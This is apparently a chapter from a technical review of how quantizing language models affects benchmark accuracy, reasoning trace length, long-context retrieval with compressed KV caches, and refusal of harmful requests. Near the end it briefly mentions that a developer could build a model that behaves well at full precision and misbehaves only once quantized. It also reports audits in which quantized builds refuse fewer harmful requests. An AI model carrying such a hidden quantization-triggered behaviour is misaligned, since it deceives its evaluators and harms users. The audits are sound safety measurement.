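Most published evidence on quantization comes from comparing a model's benchmark scores with those of its quantized copies. Kurtić and colleagues ran one of the largest comparisons, with over 500,000 evaluations of Llama-3.1 chat models in three sizes. They compared the 16-bit models with FP8 and INT8 builds, which round both weights and activations, and with INT4 builds, which round only the weights. The table gives average scores on two versions of a test collection called the Open LLM Leaderboard. V1 covers general knowledge, common sense and school maths. V2 is harder, with competition maths and graduate-level science, and its scores are scaled so that random guessing gets zero.

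| | 8B, V1 | 8B, V2 | 70B, V1 | 70B, V2 | 405B, V1 | 405B, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 74.1 | 27.6 | 84.4 | 41.7 | 86.8 | 48.7 |
| FP8 | 73.6 | 27.9 | 84.2 | 41.7 | 86.9 | 48.7 |
| INT8 | 74.3 | 28.0 | 84.3 | 40.5 | 86.2 | 47.9 |
| INT4 weights | 73.1 | 26.5 | 84.0 | 40.6 | 86.8 | 48.2 |

FP8 was close to lossless at every model size. Kurtić and colleagues found that INT8 lost an average of 1% to 3% per task. INT4 did about as well as INT8 with half as many bits per weight, probably because it did not quantize the activations. On programming tests, the 8-bit models kept 99.9% of the original score and the INT4 models kept 98.9%.

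These figures come from carefully made builds, and a build made with default settings may do worse. An earlier study had found the INT8 version of the 405B model 10 points behind FP8 on V2, and Kurtić and colleagues cut that gap to 0.7 points by tuning the quantization method.

The result also comes mostly from models that answer briefly. A reasoning model first writes out its working, often in thousands of tokens, and quantization can change any of them. Kurtić and colleagues did test six such models, which DeepSeek had made by distillation, training smaller models to imitate the output of its large R1 model. With INT4 weights, five of them kept between 97.2% and 99.5% of their average score. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept 93.5%. These scores count correct final answers, so they don't measure how much longer a model reasoned to reach them.

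### Reasoning models at 8, 4 and 3 bits

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested quantization down to 3 bits and averaged scores on five benchmarks: 120 problems from the AIME (a US mathematics competition for strong school students), the mixed-difficulty MATH-500, the easier GSM8K, graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The table shows how many points four of DeepSeek's distilled models gained or lost when quantized. The weight-only versions use AWQ. The others also quantize the KV cache and use FlatQuant, which transforms the weights and activations to reduce the effect of outliers.

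| Parameters | BF16 average | All at 8 bits | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights | All at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48.7 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −16.6 | −10.3 |
| 7B | 63.3 | +0.9 | −1.1 | −6.8 | −10.4 |
| 14B | 71.9 | −1.3 | −1.9 | −5.3 | −4.5 |
| 32B | 74.5 | +0.1 | −0.8 | −3.2 | −2.3 |

The losses at 8 bits and with 4-bit weights are small and show no clear trend with model size. At lower precision, small models lose far more than large ones. Losses also depend on the quantization method. With everything at 4 bits, the 32B model lost 2.3 points under FlatQuant but 12.2 in the MXFP4 format.

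Quantization reduced accuracy more on harder problems. With everything at 4 bits, the 32B model lost 4.2 points on AIME, 1.4 on MATH-500 and nothing on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues found that 3-bit weights lowered the AIME score of QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, by 15.0 points, while the distilled model of the same size lost 10.0. They suspect that reinforcement learning produces more specialized and fragile behaviour. They compared only one model of each kind, so the difference could have many other causes.

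The 3-bit 32B models still scored about 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench than the 16-bit 7B model, which takes up about as much memory (roughly 14.5 GB). A small full-precision model is therefore not the better choice when memory is limited.

*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning tests with general tests of knowledge and common sense. At INT3, the AWQ build of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, lost 26.8 points on the reasoning tests and 3.3 on the general ones, while the GPTQ build lost 5.4 and 2.7. On the larger Qwen3-30B, AWQ lost 6.4 points on reasoning and 4.3 on general tests, while GPTQ lost 0.1 and 1.7.

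At INT4 the gap depends a lot on the method. Plain rounding to the nearest value cut Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2025 from 76.7 to 50.0, but the AWQ build scored 80.0. Averaged over all six reasoning tests, plain rounding lost 11.3 points and AWQ gained 0.7. A third model, Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, lost more on reasoning than on general tests with three of four INT4 methods, but its scores are hard to interpret. It got only 44% on GSM8K at full precision, and it scored zero on LiveCodeBench because its output was incompatible with the test software. Some of the Qwen scores also look odd, such as the 34% that one 3-bit build of Qwen3-4B got on LiveCodeBench, against 15% for the original. The evidence that INT4 harms reasoning in particular is therefore weak for well-made builds, while the evidence for INT3 is much stronger.

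### Longer traces at equal accuracy

Lian and colleagues' results were more consistent for trace length, which they measured as the percentage increase in tokens in each model's trace, averaged over the six reasoning tests.

| Build | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| INT4, plain rounding | +42.5% | +43.0% |
| INT4, AWQ | +8.2% | +14.4% |
| INT4, GPTQ | +12.0% | +3.7% |
| INT3, AWQ | +276.1% | +32.8% |
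| INT3, GPTQ | +48.7% | +19.0% |

Quantized models often produced longer reasoning traces with little or no loss of accuracy. Qwen3-30B averaged 74.8 on the reasoning tests at full precision and 75.6 after plain rounding to INT4, with traces 43% longer. Its INT3 GPTQ build scored 74.7 with traces 19% longer. The largest percentage increases came mainly from easier tasks on which the unquantized model's traces were short. Under INT3 AWQ, Qwen3-4B's traces grew more than tenfold on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, but by only 45% on AIME, where they were already over 21,000 tokens long.

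Longer traces can cancel the speedup from quantization. The 4-bit software in the study generated tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the 16-bit version, so a trace 20% to 40% longer cancels that gain. On BBH, a set of mixed reasoning problems, Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds at 16 bits and 292 seconds at INT4. Users may also pay for the extra tokens if the provider bills by length.

Tool use showed the same pattern, with an additional loss of accuracy at 3 bits. On a test in which the model calls software functions over several turns, the INT4 GPTQ build of Qwen3-4B wrote 13.3% more reasoning tokens, and its accuracy fell from 52.1% to 50.9%. The INT3 GPTQ build of Qwen3-30B had lost almost no accuracy on the reasoning tests, but its accuracy on this test fell from 55.9% to 47.3%. A build that keeps its accuracy on maths and code can therefore still lose accuracy on a task that combines reasoning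 with other steps.

Calibration text had a large effect on accuracy and trace length. When Lian and colleagues calibrated a 3-bit GPTQ build of Qwen3-4B on Wikipedia text, it averaged 28% accuracy and 30,000 tokens per trace. Calibrating on maths reasoning that the original model had written raised accuracy to 65% and cut the average trace to 12,000 tokens.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found longer replies only at 3 bits or with everything at 4 bits, not with 4-bit weights alone. The two studies used different models, and Liu and colleagues sampled the replies, whereas Lian and colleagues used greedy decoding on 100 questions per test (30 for AIME). Excluding plain rounding, the INT4 increases averaged between 4% and 14%, small enough for these differences to matter. Both studies found longer replies at 3 bits.

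### Whether the extra reasoning helps

Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, tested whether longer traces help quantized models make up for their less precise weights, and found that much of the extra text does not help. They studied five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. As in the work of Liu and colleagues, 4-bit weights changed little and the effects appeared under heavier quantization. In the most extreme case, 3-bit AWQ quantization lowered the distilled 1.5B model's MATH-500 score from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its average trace from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens.

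They first sorted the wrong answers by cause. They labelled some errors by hand, then used GPT-5 to label the rest with a prompt whose labels had matched the human ones over 95% of the time. They call an error overthinking when the trace reaches the right answer and then abandons it. The full-precision model made 72 errors on the 500 problems, 19 of them from overthinking. The 3-bit AWQ build made 265 errors, 139 of them from overthinking. The GPTQ build made 39 overthinking errors, and the build with everything at 4 bits made 64.

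This count includes only failures, so it misses any cases where going back over an answer corrected a mistake. The second test measures the net effect. At every step, Lotfi and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the logits of 50 tokens that signal hesitation or a change of course, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". If the extra deliberation helped on balance, accuracy should have fallen.

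On the 1.5B model, averaged over six quantized builds and five benchmarks, the penalty shortened traces by 12% to 23%, depending on its strength, while accuracy held steady or rose slightly. Penalizing 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Penalizing the tokens that quantization disturbed least, mainly mathematical symbols and formatting, lengthened traces by up to 41% and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 points.

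For the 3-bit AWQ build, the best penalty reduced overthinking errors from 139 to 58 and total errors from 265 to 194. The penalty therefore removed 71 of the 193 errors that quantization had added, a little over a third. Choosing the best penalty strength for each build somewhat inflates these accuracy figures.

The choice of tokens fits the account of decision margins. Lotfi and colleagues compared the predictions of the original and 3-bit models token by token on identical text. The predictions diverged most where the original model's next-token prediction was uncertain (a rank correlation of 0.92), and hesitation words are two to four times as common among the leading candidates at such points. A small error there can start another round of checking. The penalty also shortened the full-precision models' traces by 5.6% to 10.0%, so quantization amplifies a tendency the models already have.

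Hesitation does not explain every loss of accuracy from quantization. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a small model trained to let the user set the length of its reasoning. The 4-bit GPTQ version scored clearly lower than the unquantized one on maths, science and law-school admission questions at every length they tried, from 512 to 3,600 tokens.

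### A loss that the average hides

A quantized model can keep its average score and still lose a particular ability. *Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) compared 16-bit models with models quantized to the 4-bit NF4 format. Each prompt set an attribute of a named subject, such as mood or favourite colour, and then overwrote it many times. The model had to report the latest value. Accuracy falls as earlier values accumulate and interfere with the answer. The table shows each model's accuracy over all trials and at one high level of interference.

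| Model | All trials, 16-bit | All trials, 4-bit | High interference, 16-bit | High interference, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.6% | 96.5% | 81.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.6% | 72.4% | 44.0% | 37.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 57.2% | 59.5% | 61.8% | 54.0% |

Qwen lost about one point of accuracy overall but nearly 13 points in the high-interference trials, which had 64 values of the same attribute. Phi-3.5-mini improved overall but lost almost 8 points in those trials. In Qwen's 300 high-interference trials, 40 answers went from right to wrong and only 2 from wrong to right, whereas on general benchmarks such changes often cancel out.

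Nearly all the errors, at every precision, were earlier values of the same attribute. When the attributes were numbers, such as a temperature or a stock price, the 4-bit builds instead did relatively better as interference grew. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati suggest that rounding blurs the distinction between words of similar meaning, which would explain both results, but they did not examine the models' internal activations. They chose the interference level for each model to avoid scores near the top or bottom of the range, which makes differences easier to see, but an analysis of all levels also found that the 4-bit penalty grew with the number of overwritten words. The results cover one quantization library and models of at most about 7 billion parameters.

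A loss of refusal behaviour is even easier to miss than this kind of memory failure. The maths, science and code tests in this section contain no harmful requests, so a build could stop refusing such requests altogether without any change in its score.

### Model size and training

Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, looked for a general rule behind the losses of small models. They quantized more than 1,500 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Their main formula comes from the Pythia models, which have between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. It gives the increase in prediction loss (the logarithm of perplexity) as

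ΔL ≈ 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters (leaving out those that represent the vocabulary) and P the number of bits per weight. Ten times as many parameters divide the damage by about 1.7, while ten times as much training text multiplies it by about 3.4. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies it by 4.9.

Their explanation is that the weights change a lot early in training, so the model has to work despite large changes. Late in training, the weights change only in the third or fourth decimal place, and the model comes to depend on this precision. Rounding then changes the weights much more than recent training did. If the formula held at larger scales, models trained on 100 trillion tokens would perform much worse when quantized to 2 or 3 bits.

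In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) studied models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. They found that the damage from quantization depends more on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, than on the amount of training text. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, quantization error stayed nearly flat through about ten trillion tokens at a constant learning rate and rose sharply once the rate fell. The researchers also trained a much smaller model themselves, and runs of 10 to 100 billion tokens ended with similar errors.

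This objection is serious because late checkpoints in an ordinary training run combine more training text with a lower learning rate, and Ouyang and colleagues did not separate the two. The mechanism may still be much the same, since a low learning rate makes late updates small. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found signs that the model settles into a narrower valley of the loss, where the same error in the weights raises the loss more. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints reduced the damage from quantization, so heavy training need not make a model hard to quantize.

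They also quantized SmolLM3 to 3 bits after each later stage of its training. Quantization did much more damage after the stage that added general reasoning, then less after the fine-tuning and preference training that followed. This result comes from only one model, but it suggests that a developer's choices after pretraining affect how well reasoning survives quantization.

Many of the largest recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so it isn't obvious whether they should behave like large models or like small ones with the same number of active parameters. Qwen3-30B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, behaved more like a large model in tests by Lian and colleagues. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on a larger mixture-of-experts model, reports that a standard conversion to NVFP4,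 with the attention layers left at higher precision, lowered the score from 83.5 to 83.0 on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, from 79.9 to 79.3 on GPQA and from 72.9 to 70.2 on LiveCodeBench. A better choice of scales raised the LiveCodeBench score to 71.4. These results, from Nvidia's tests of its own model, fit the pattern in which hard generation tasks lose most.

### How small a loss these tests can detect

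Many of the largest reported losses are on AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Scores vary widely even when the model stays the same. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran the distilled 1.5B model with 16 seeds, and its score on AIME 2024 ranged from 18.3 to 36.7.

Averaging many runs reduces the noise considerably. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averaged 32 answers per problem and still found a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points between seeds, so it treats differences of a point or less as noise. Kurtić and colleagues averaged 20 answers and reported a spread of about 4 to 9 points on AIME. If that is the standard deviation between runs, the standard error of the difference between two builds is roughly 2 points. The 5.5-point loss of the 1.5B model's INT4 build is therefore probably real, but the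 3-point loss of the distilled 8B Llama model could be chance.

Lian and colleagues ran only one greedy trace per AIME problem, so small differences in score may be noise. Plain rounding lowered the score from 76.7 to 50.0, a net loss of eight problems, which is hard to attribute to noise. AWQ raised it from 76.7 to 80.0, a net gain of only one problem.

*Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) has the most precise measurements of AIME losses here, with 48 runs per problem. Converting a reasoning model to NVFP4 without further training lowered its score from 73.0 to 69.4 on AIME 2024 and from 63.5 to 58.7 on AIME 2025. Sampling error is at most about 2 points on each difference, so rounding both weights and activations to 4 bits did reduce accuracy. Training the quantized copy recovered part of the loss.

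## Benchmark experiments on long inputs and a compressed KV cache

Reasoning benchmarks mostly pair a short prompt with a long answer. Long prompts, such as a contract or a whole novel, need separate tests because of how attention uses the KV cache. For each new token, an attention head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with the stored key of every earlier token, which gives one score per token. It then converts the scores to attention weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to the score, and outputs the weighted average of the stored values. An error in a stored key or value therefore affects the calculation for every later token. Quantizing the model's weights adds further errors, because the model uses those weights to compute the queries, keys and values.

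Retrieval also gets harder as the text grows, because one position has to stand out from all the others. Suppose the right token scores 10 points higher than each of N other tokens. Its attention weight is then e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + N), which is 96% with 1,000 other tokens and 15% with 128,000. If rounding lowers its score by 1, the weight falls to 89% in the short text and 6% in the long one, which are relative losses of 7% and 59%. Real models combine many attention heads and are probably less fragile than this, but an error that has little effect at 1,000 tokens can matter at 128,000.

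### Quantized weights on long inputs

*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested two Llama 3.1 models and three Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It compared the 16-bit models with versions quantized to FP8, to 8 bits with GPTQ, and to 4 bits with AWQ, GPTQ or NF4. None of the quantized versions compresses the KV cache.

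Three of the tasks had inputs of up to 128K tokens. In RULER, the model must find one or more facts hidden in a long English text. ONERULER uses the same kind of task in 26 languages and includes questions whose answer is missing from the text. In NoCha, the model is given a book and judges pairs of similar claims about it, one true and one false. A pair counts only if the model judges both claims correctly.

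Averaged over these tasks and two that ask for long answers, neither 8-bit method lost more than 0.8 points. AWQ lost 1.8, 4-bit GPTQ 2.7 and NF4 6.9. On RULER, all the quantized models did about as well as the originals at 8K tokens, and the large losses appeared at 64K and 128K. At 128K, the average 4-bit loss reached 23%. *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* had reported negligible losses on RULER, but Mekala and colleagues point out that its average included inputs as short as 8K.

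The 4-bit losses varied widely between models and benchmarks. NF4 lowered Llama-3.1-70B's ONERULER score by 59 points, while the similarly sized Qwen2.5-72B gained 0.6. NF4 also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's RULER score by 30.7 points, yet the NF4 build scored highest of that model's builds on ONERULER. These results matter in practice because the NF4 builds came from bitsandbytes, which the Hugging Face library uses by default when someone requests a 4-bit model.

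Losses on ONERULER were larger outside English. The 4-bit methods lowered scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points in English, but NF4 lowered them by 14 points in other widely used languages and 8.4 in languages with little training text. One model may account for most of the 14-point drop, since a 59-point loss in one of five models lowers the average by almost 12. The study found no consistent difference between scripts, or between languages with more and less training text.

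NoCha provides little evidence about the effect of quantization because the original models got only about 30% of the pairs right, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Writing short biographies, a task with longer answers, was more informative. Llama-3.1-70B made no checkable claim in 29% of its replies at 16 bits and in 52% with NF4. The quantized model answered less often, which an accuracy score counts as lost knowledge.

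### An 8-bit cache

*The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, by Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, tests vLLM's FP8 cache. The team are engineers at Amazon's cloud division and Red Hat who also develop vLLM. They set every scale to 1.0, so calibrated scales should do at least as well. The setting they tested also runs the attention arithmetic in FP8, and the results include their fix for a fault in how one kernel added up numbers. For long inputs they used MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several similar requests and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them.

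Llama-3.3-70B kept 97% to 98% of its original score, averaged over input lengths up to 128K tokens. Over lengths up to 256K, Qwen3-30B kept 94% with 16-bit weights and 98% with FP8 weights. Qwen3.5-27B kept its full score over lengths up to a million tokens. On reasoning tests with answers tens of thousands of tokens long, the FP8 cache lowered scores by at most 1 to 2 points.

The 6% loss on Qwen3-30B may be mostly noise, because its 16-bit scores are unstable and sometimes rise with input length. The Llama result is weak evidence about the longest inputs, since that model scores below 10% at 128K even with a 16-bit cache. The loss on Kimi-K2.5 was small, but it is clearer evidence of real damage because it appeared at every length. Kübler and colleagues recommend calibrated scales for such models.

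The same cache format severely reduces accuracy in some models. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, 2026) found that vLLM's FP8 cache lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 71.2% to 1.6%. MATH-500 problems are short, so input length did not cause the drop. Models in the Qwen2 family add a learned constant to every key, and in the first layer of one 7B model this constant made up 98% of the key's size. The gaps between FP8 values widen as numbers get larger. Near 300, neighbouring E4M3 values are 32 apart, so 290 and 300 both round to 288. Rounding therefore erases the small differences between tokens' keys.

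Keeping only the first layer's cache at 16 bits restored the score to 72.0% on the first 200 problems. DeepSeek's distilled 8B Llama model, which has no such constant, lost only 1.4 points under FP8. An operator could easily have caught this failure because perplexity rose 37-fold.

### Caches at 4 and 3 bits

TurboQuant, a method from Zandieh and colleagues, rotates each key vector to spread outliers across all its channels, then replaces each number with the nearest of a small set of values. Red Hat's vLLM developers tested several versions of it. The table shows Qwen3-30B's MRCR scores from *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* by Kurtić, Goin and Marques, averaged over lengths up to 256K tokens.

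| Cache | Bits per key | Bits per value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 16 | 45.8 |
| FP8 | 8 | 8 | 43.1 |
| TurboQuant | 8 | 4 | 43.0 |
| TurboQuant | 4 | 4 | 42.3 |
| TurboQuant | 3 | 4 | 33.5 |
| TurboQuant | 3 | 3 | 31.2 |

The first three scores are within the run-to-run variation, and the 4-bit version scored slightly lower. The versions with 3-bit keys lost about 30% of the original score, mostly on inputs of 128K and 256K. On long reasoning tasks, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B kept 96% of its accuracy with the 4-bit cache and lost about 20 points with 3-bit keys. MiniMax-M2.7, which has over 200 billion parameters, lost up to 8 points on the hardest tasks with 3-bit keys. vLLM's TurboQuant setting leaves the first and last two layers uncompressed, so even these losses occurred with part of the cache uncompressed.

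Reports disagree on how much an NVFP4 cache lowers benchmark scores. NVIDIA, which developed the format, claims a loss below 1%. In its *Optimizing Inference for Long Context and Large Batch Sizes*, a 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model falls from 95.6% to 94.6% on RULER at 64K tokens. *BitDecoding-FP4* (Du, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses from the plain NVFP4 cache in vLLM. *NVFP4-MLA* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by another NVIDIA team, also reports much larger losses on two models that store keys and values as one shared compressed vector per token. The table shows scores with a 16-bit cache and with plain NVFP4. LongBench Pro and AA-LCR test how well models use long documents.

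| Model | Tested by | RULER | MRCR | LongBench Pro | AA-LCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Du and colleagues | 96.3 → 80.0 | 38.8 → 28.8 | 53.3 → 44.9 | – |
| Qwen3-30B | Du and colleagues | 98.4 → 89.4 | 43.4 → 28.4 | 60.8 → 50.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Ni and colleagues | 93.0 → 90.5 | 36.4 → 29.5 | – | 52.5 → 46.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | Ni and colleagues | 97.0 → 96.0 | 85.0 → 75.2 | – | 81.8 → 77.3 |

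The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. Kimi-K3 lost one point on RULER, as the large Qwen3 model did in NVIDIA's test, but nearly ten on MRCR. NVIDIA's claim may therefore be accurate for RULER but misleading about long inputs in general.

Another difference is that NVIDIA's original version converts the cache to FP8 before computing attention, whereas Ni and colleagues computed attention in 4 bits as well. Du and colleagues show why 4-bit attention is risky. When they also stored the query in NVFP4, its rounding caused 60% of the error in the attention scores. Rounding also affected the attention weights. If the largest weight in a block of 16 is below about 0.6% of the top token's, the block's scale rounds to zero and all 16 tokens contribute nothing to the attention output. This happened to nearly 90% of blocks in long reasoning traces.

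Both papers also present corrected 4-bit caches, which came within half a point of the 16-bit average. A weak baseline would make these corrections look better, but *CarrierKV* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports a similar drop for plain NVFP4 on Qwen3-4B, from 92.6 to 79.4 on RULER at 32K tokens. A 4-bit cache can therefore be accurate enough, but it often needs more than a plain conversion.

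NVIDIA ships its recent model with an FP8 cache. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that builds with 4-bit weights kept a median of 99.36% of the reference accuracy with an NVFP4 cache and 99.52% with an FP8 cache, and attributes the choice of FP8 to speed and software support.

In *UltraQuant*, Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues at AMD (2026) tested a 4-bit cache on software agents, which reread a long context at every step. They stored the cache in MXFP4 except in the first and last two layers. With this cache, MiniMax-M2.5 solved 59 of 100 programming tasks instead of 62, and Qwen3-235B solved 24 instead of 28. Qwen3-235B solved only 21 with the higher-precision FP8, which suggests that differences of this size are largely noise. MiniMax-M2.5's RULER score fell from 74.0 to 67.1, which is harder to dismiss as noise, though Qwen3.5-35B's score did not fall on the same test.

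### Why keys often need more bits than values

In the TurboQuant results, reducing keys from four bits to three lowered the benchmark score by 8.8 points, and doing the same to values lowered it by another 2.3. *D-Quant* (2026) gives the usual explanation. An error in a key changes the attention score, and the exponential function magnifies the change. Raising an attention score by 1 multiplies that token's weight by 2.7 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. An error in a value enters only after this step, and averaging over many tokens cancels part of it.

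Gupta and Li (2026), in *Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding with Quantized Draft KV Cache*, tested this by adding random noise, at 3% of the typical size of the numbers, to the cache of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model's top choice of next token stayed the same 99.2% of the time with noise in the values, but only 61.7% of the time with noise in the keys. This result probably overstates the general difference, because Qwen2.5 keys contain the large constant that Zhang described, so noise that is small relative to the whole key can be large relative to the part that varies between tokens.

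Much of the difference comes from outlier channels in the keys, which widen the quantization steps for all the other channels unless each channel has its own scale. Gupta and Li measured how often a large model accepted tokens proposed by a smaller model with a quantized cache. With one scale per token, the acceptance rate was 10.9 points higher with 8-bit keys and 4-bit values than with 4-bit keys and 8-bit values. With per-channel scales for the keys, it was 0.25 points lower.

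Outliers only partly explain why keys are more sensitive to quantization than values. In a test of retrieval from 16K tokens at a lower bit budget, per-channel scales reduced the advantage of 4-bit keys with 2-bit values over 2-bit keys with 4-bit values from 81 points to 16. *VecInfer* (2025) also found that keys were more sensitive even after suppressing their outliers.

Per-channel scales have drawbacks. According to *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026), the scales and offsets of one well-known method add about 25% to the stored cache. Chips that multiply 4-bit numbers directly also require each scale to cover neighbouring channels of a single token, which rules out per-channel scales for keys. Du and colleagues instead subtract each channel's average from the keys and then rotate them. Subtracting the average leaves the attention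 weights unchanged, because it shifts every token's score by the same amount and the weights depend only on differences between scores.

Rotation and subtracting the averages both matter. On Qwen3-8B, Zhang found that rotation alone increased the KL divergence relative to the original model's predictions from 0.029 to 0.281, because it spread the large averages into every channel. Subtracting the averages as well, with the first four tokens kept at 16 bits, reduced the divergence to 0.0125.

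Leaving a sensitive layer unquantized is simpler, but it may not be enough at 4 bits. With plain NVFP4, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored zero on MATH-500. Keeping the first layer at 16 bits raised this to 65.9%, 5.3 points below the original. Zhang's full method, which also subtracts the averages, reached 72.0%.

### Finding one fact and using the whole text

The easiest retrieval tests cannot distinguish a good cache from a bad one. *E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression* (2026) hid a single fact in texts of 4K to 16K tokens, and five models found it every time, even with 2-bit caches. Retrieval is much harder when the text contains similar distractors. In *CarrierKV*'s tests of Qwen3-4B, plain NVFP4 lowered the score on RULER's hardest multi-key task from 87 to 43.

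With a compressed cache, tasks that draw on the whole text can fail even at modest lengths. In variable tracking, a model follows a chain of assignments scattered through the input. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B did this perfectly at 4K and 8K tokens with a 16-bit cache, but scored only 0.23 and 0.20 with a simple 4-bit integer cache. On questions about a passage in the text, the 4-bit cache lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.43 at 4K, and by more at 8K, from 0.60 to 0.16.

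Even so, retrieval is sometimes the more sensitive test. Zhang found no difference above 0.6 points between cache formats on LongBench, a set of question-answering and summarization tasks. On retrieval that required telling apart several similar facts at 120K tokens, most 4-bit formats lost 6 to 12 points and MXFP4 lost 45 to 50. Most LongBench documents are far shorter, which may explain the difference. A useful test therefore needs a demanding task and inputs as long as those in actual use.

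An evaluation should also use the same combination of weights and cache that will be deployed. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) studied a 27-billion-parameter model in which only 16 of 64 layers have a KV cache. An uncalibrated FP8 cache raised perplexity at 32K tokens by 0.13 with 16-bit weights and by 0.41 with 4-bit weights, though the 4-bit model still scored 100 on RULER. Calibrated scales removed 83% of the 0.41 increase.

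These tests also contain no harmful requests, and measuring how accuracy falls with length cannot replace a refusal test. When Xu and colleagues put up to 8,192 tokens of filler before harmful requests, the loss of refusals under a 4-bit cache did not grow systematically with length.

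## Audits of refusal in models with quantized weights

An audit of refusal gives the same harmful requests to a model and its quantized builds and compares how often each refuses. The results of these audits have never agreed well. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness, compared with coarser compression. Two audits from June 2026 differ more sharply. One found that refusal fell substantially in most of its AWQ and GPTQ builds, while the other found 4-bit AWQ harmless for most models.

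These audits cover ordinary quantization, where nobody intends the model's behaviour to change. A developer can also build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only once someone quantizes it.

### Ten builds with stable text quality and fewer refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether safety tests can be skipped when a quantized build's text quality has held up. The audit covers six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters, in GGUF formats from 16 bits down to about 2.5 bits per weight and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. Of the 51 pairs of model and format, six are baselines. In ten of the other 45, text quality roughly held or improved while refusal fell by 11 to 68 points. Seven of these ten are among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds.

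The table lists the ten cases, with changes in percentage points. BERTScore is the quality measure. The keyword column, which was used to select the cases, counts replies that contain one of about 15 stock phrases. The judge column comes from Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), an earlier report on the same builds, in which a language model decided whether each reply was a refusal. That report has judge results for AWQ and GPTQ on only the four smaller models, which leaves two gaps in the column.

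| Model | Build | BERTScore | Refusal, keyword | Refusal, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | – |
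| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | – |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.7 |

Five builds lost more than 20 points on both measures, so their losses are not an artefact of the keyword list. The three GGUF cases are much weaker, because their judged losses are all below the ten-point threshold that Kadadekar set for inclusion.

Keyword matching is least accurate for Mistral-7B. Its 8-bit baseline refuses 23.6% of the requests by keyword count but 91.3% according to the judge, because it tends to decline in words that are not on the list. A Mistral build could lose 12 or 16 points on the keyword count just by changing its phrasing. However, Kadadekar reports judged changes of up to 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. Both exceed every judged loss in the table, so they must come from one of the 7B models or from a later round of judging.

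Kadadekar also had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten cases changed category. This is good evidence that the two judges are consistent with each other, but it does not validate the keyword count used to categorise the cases.

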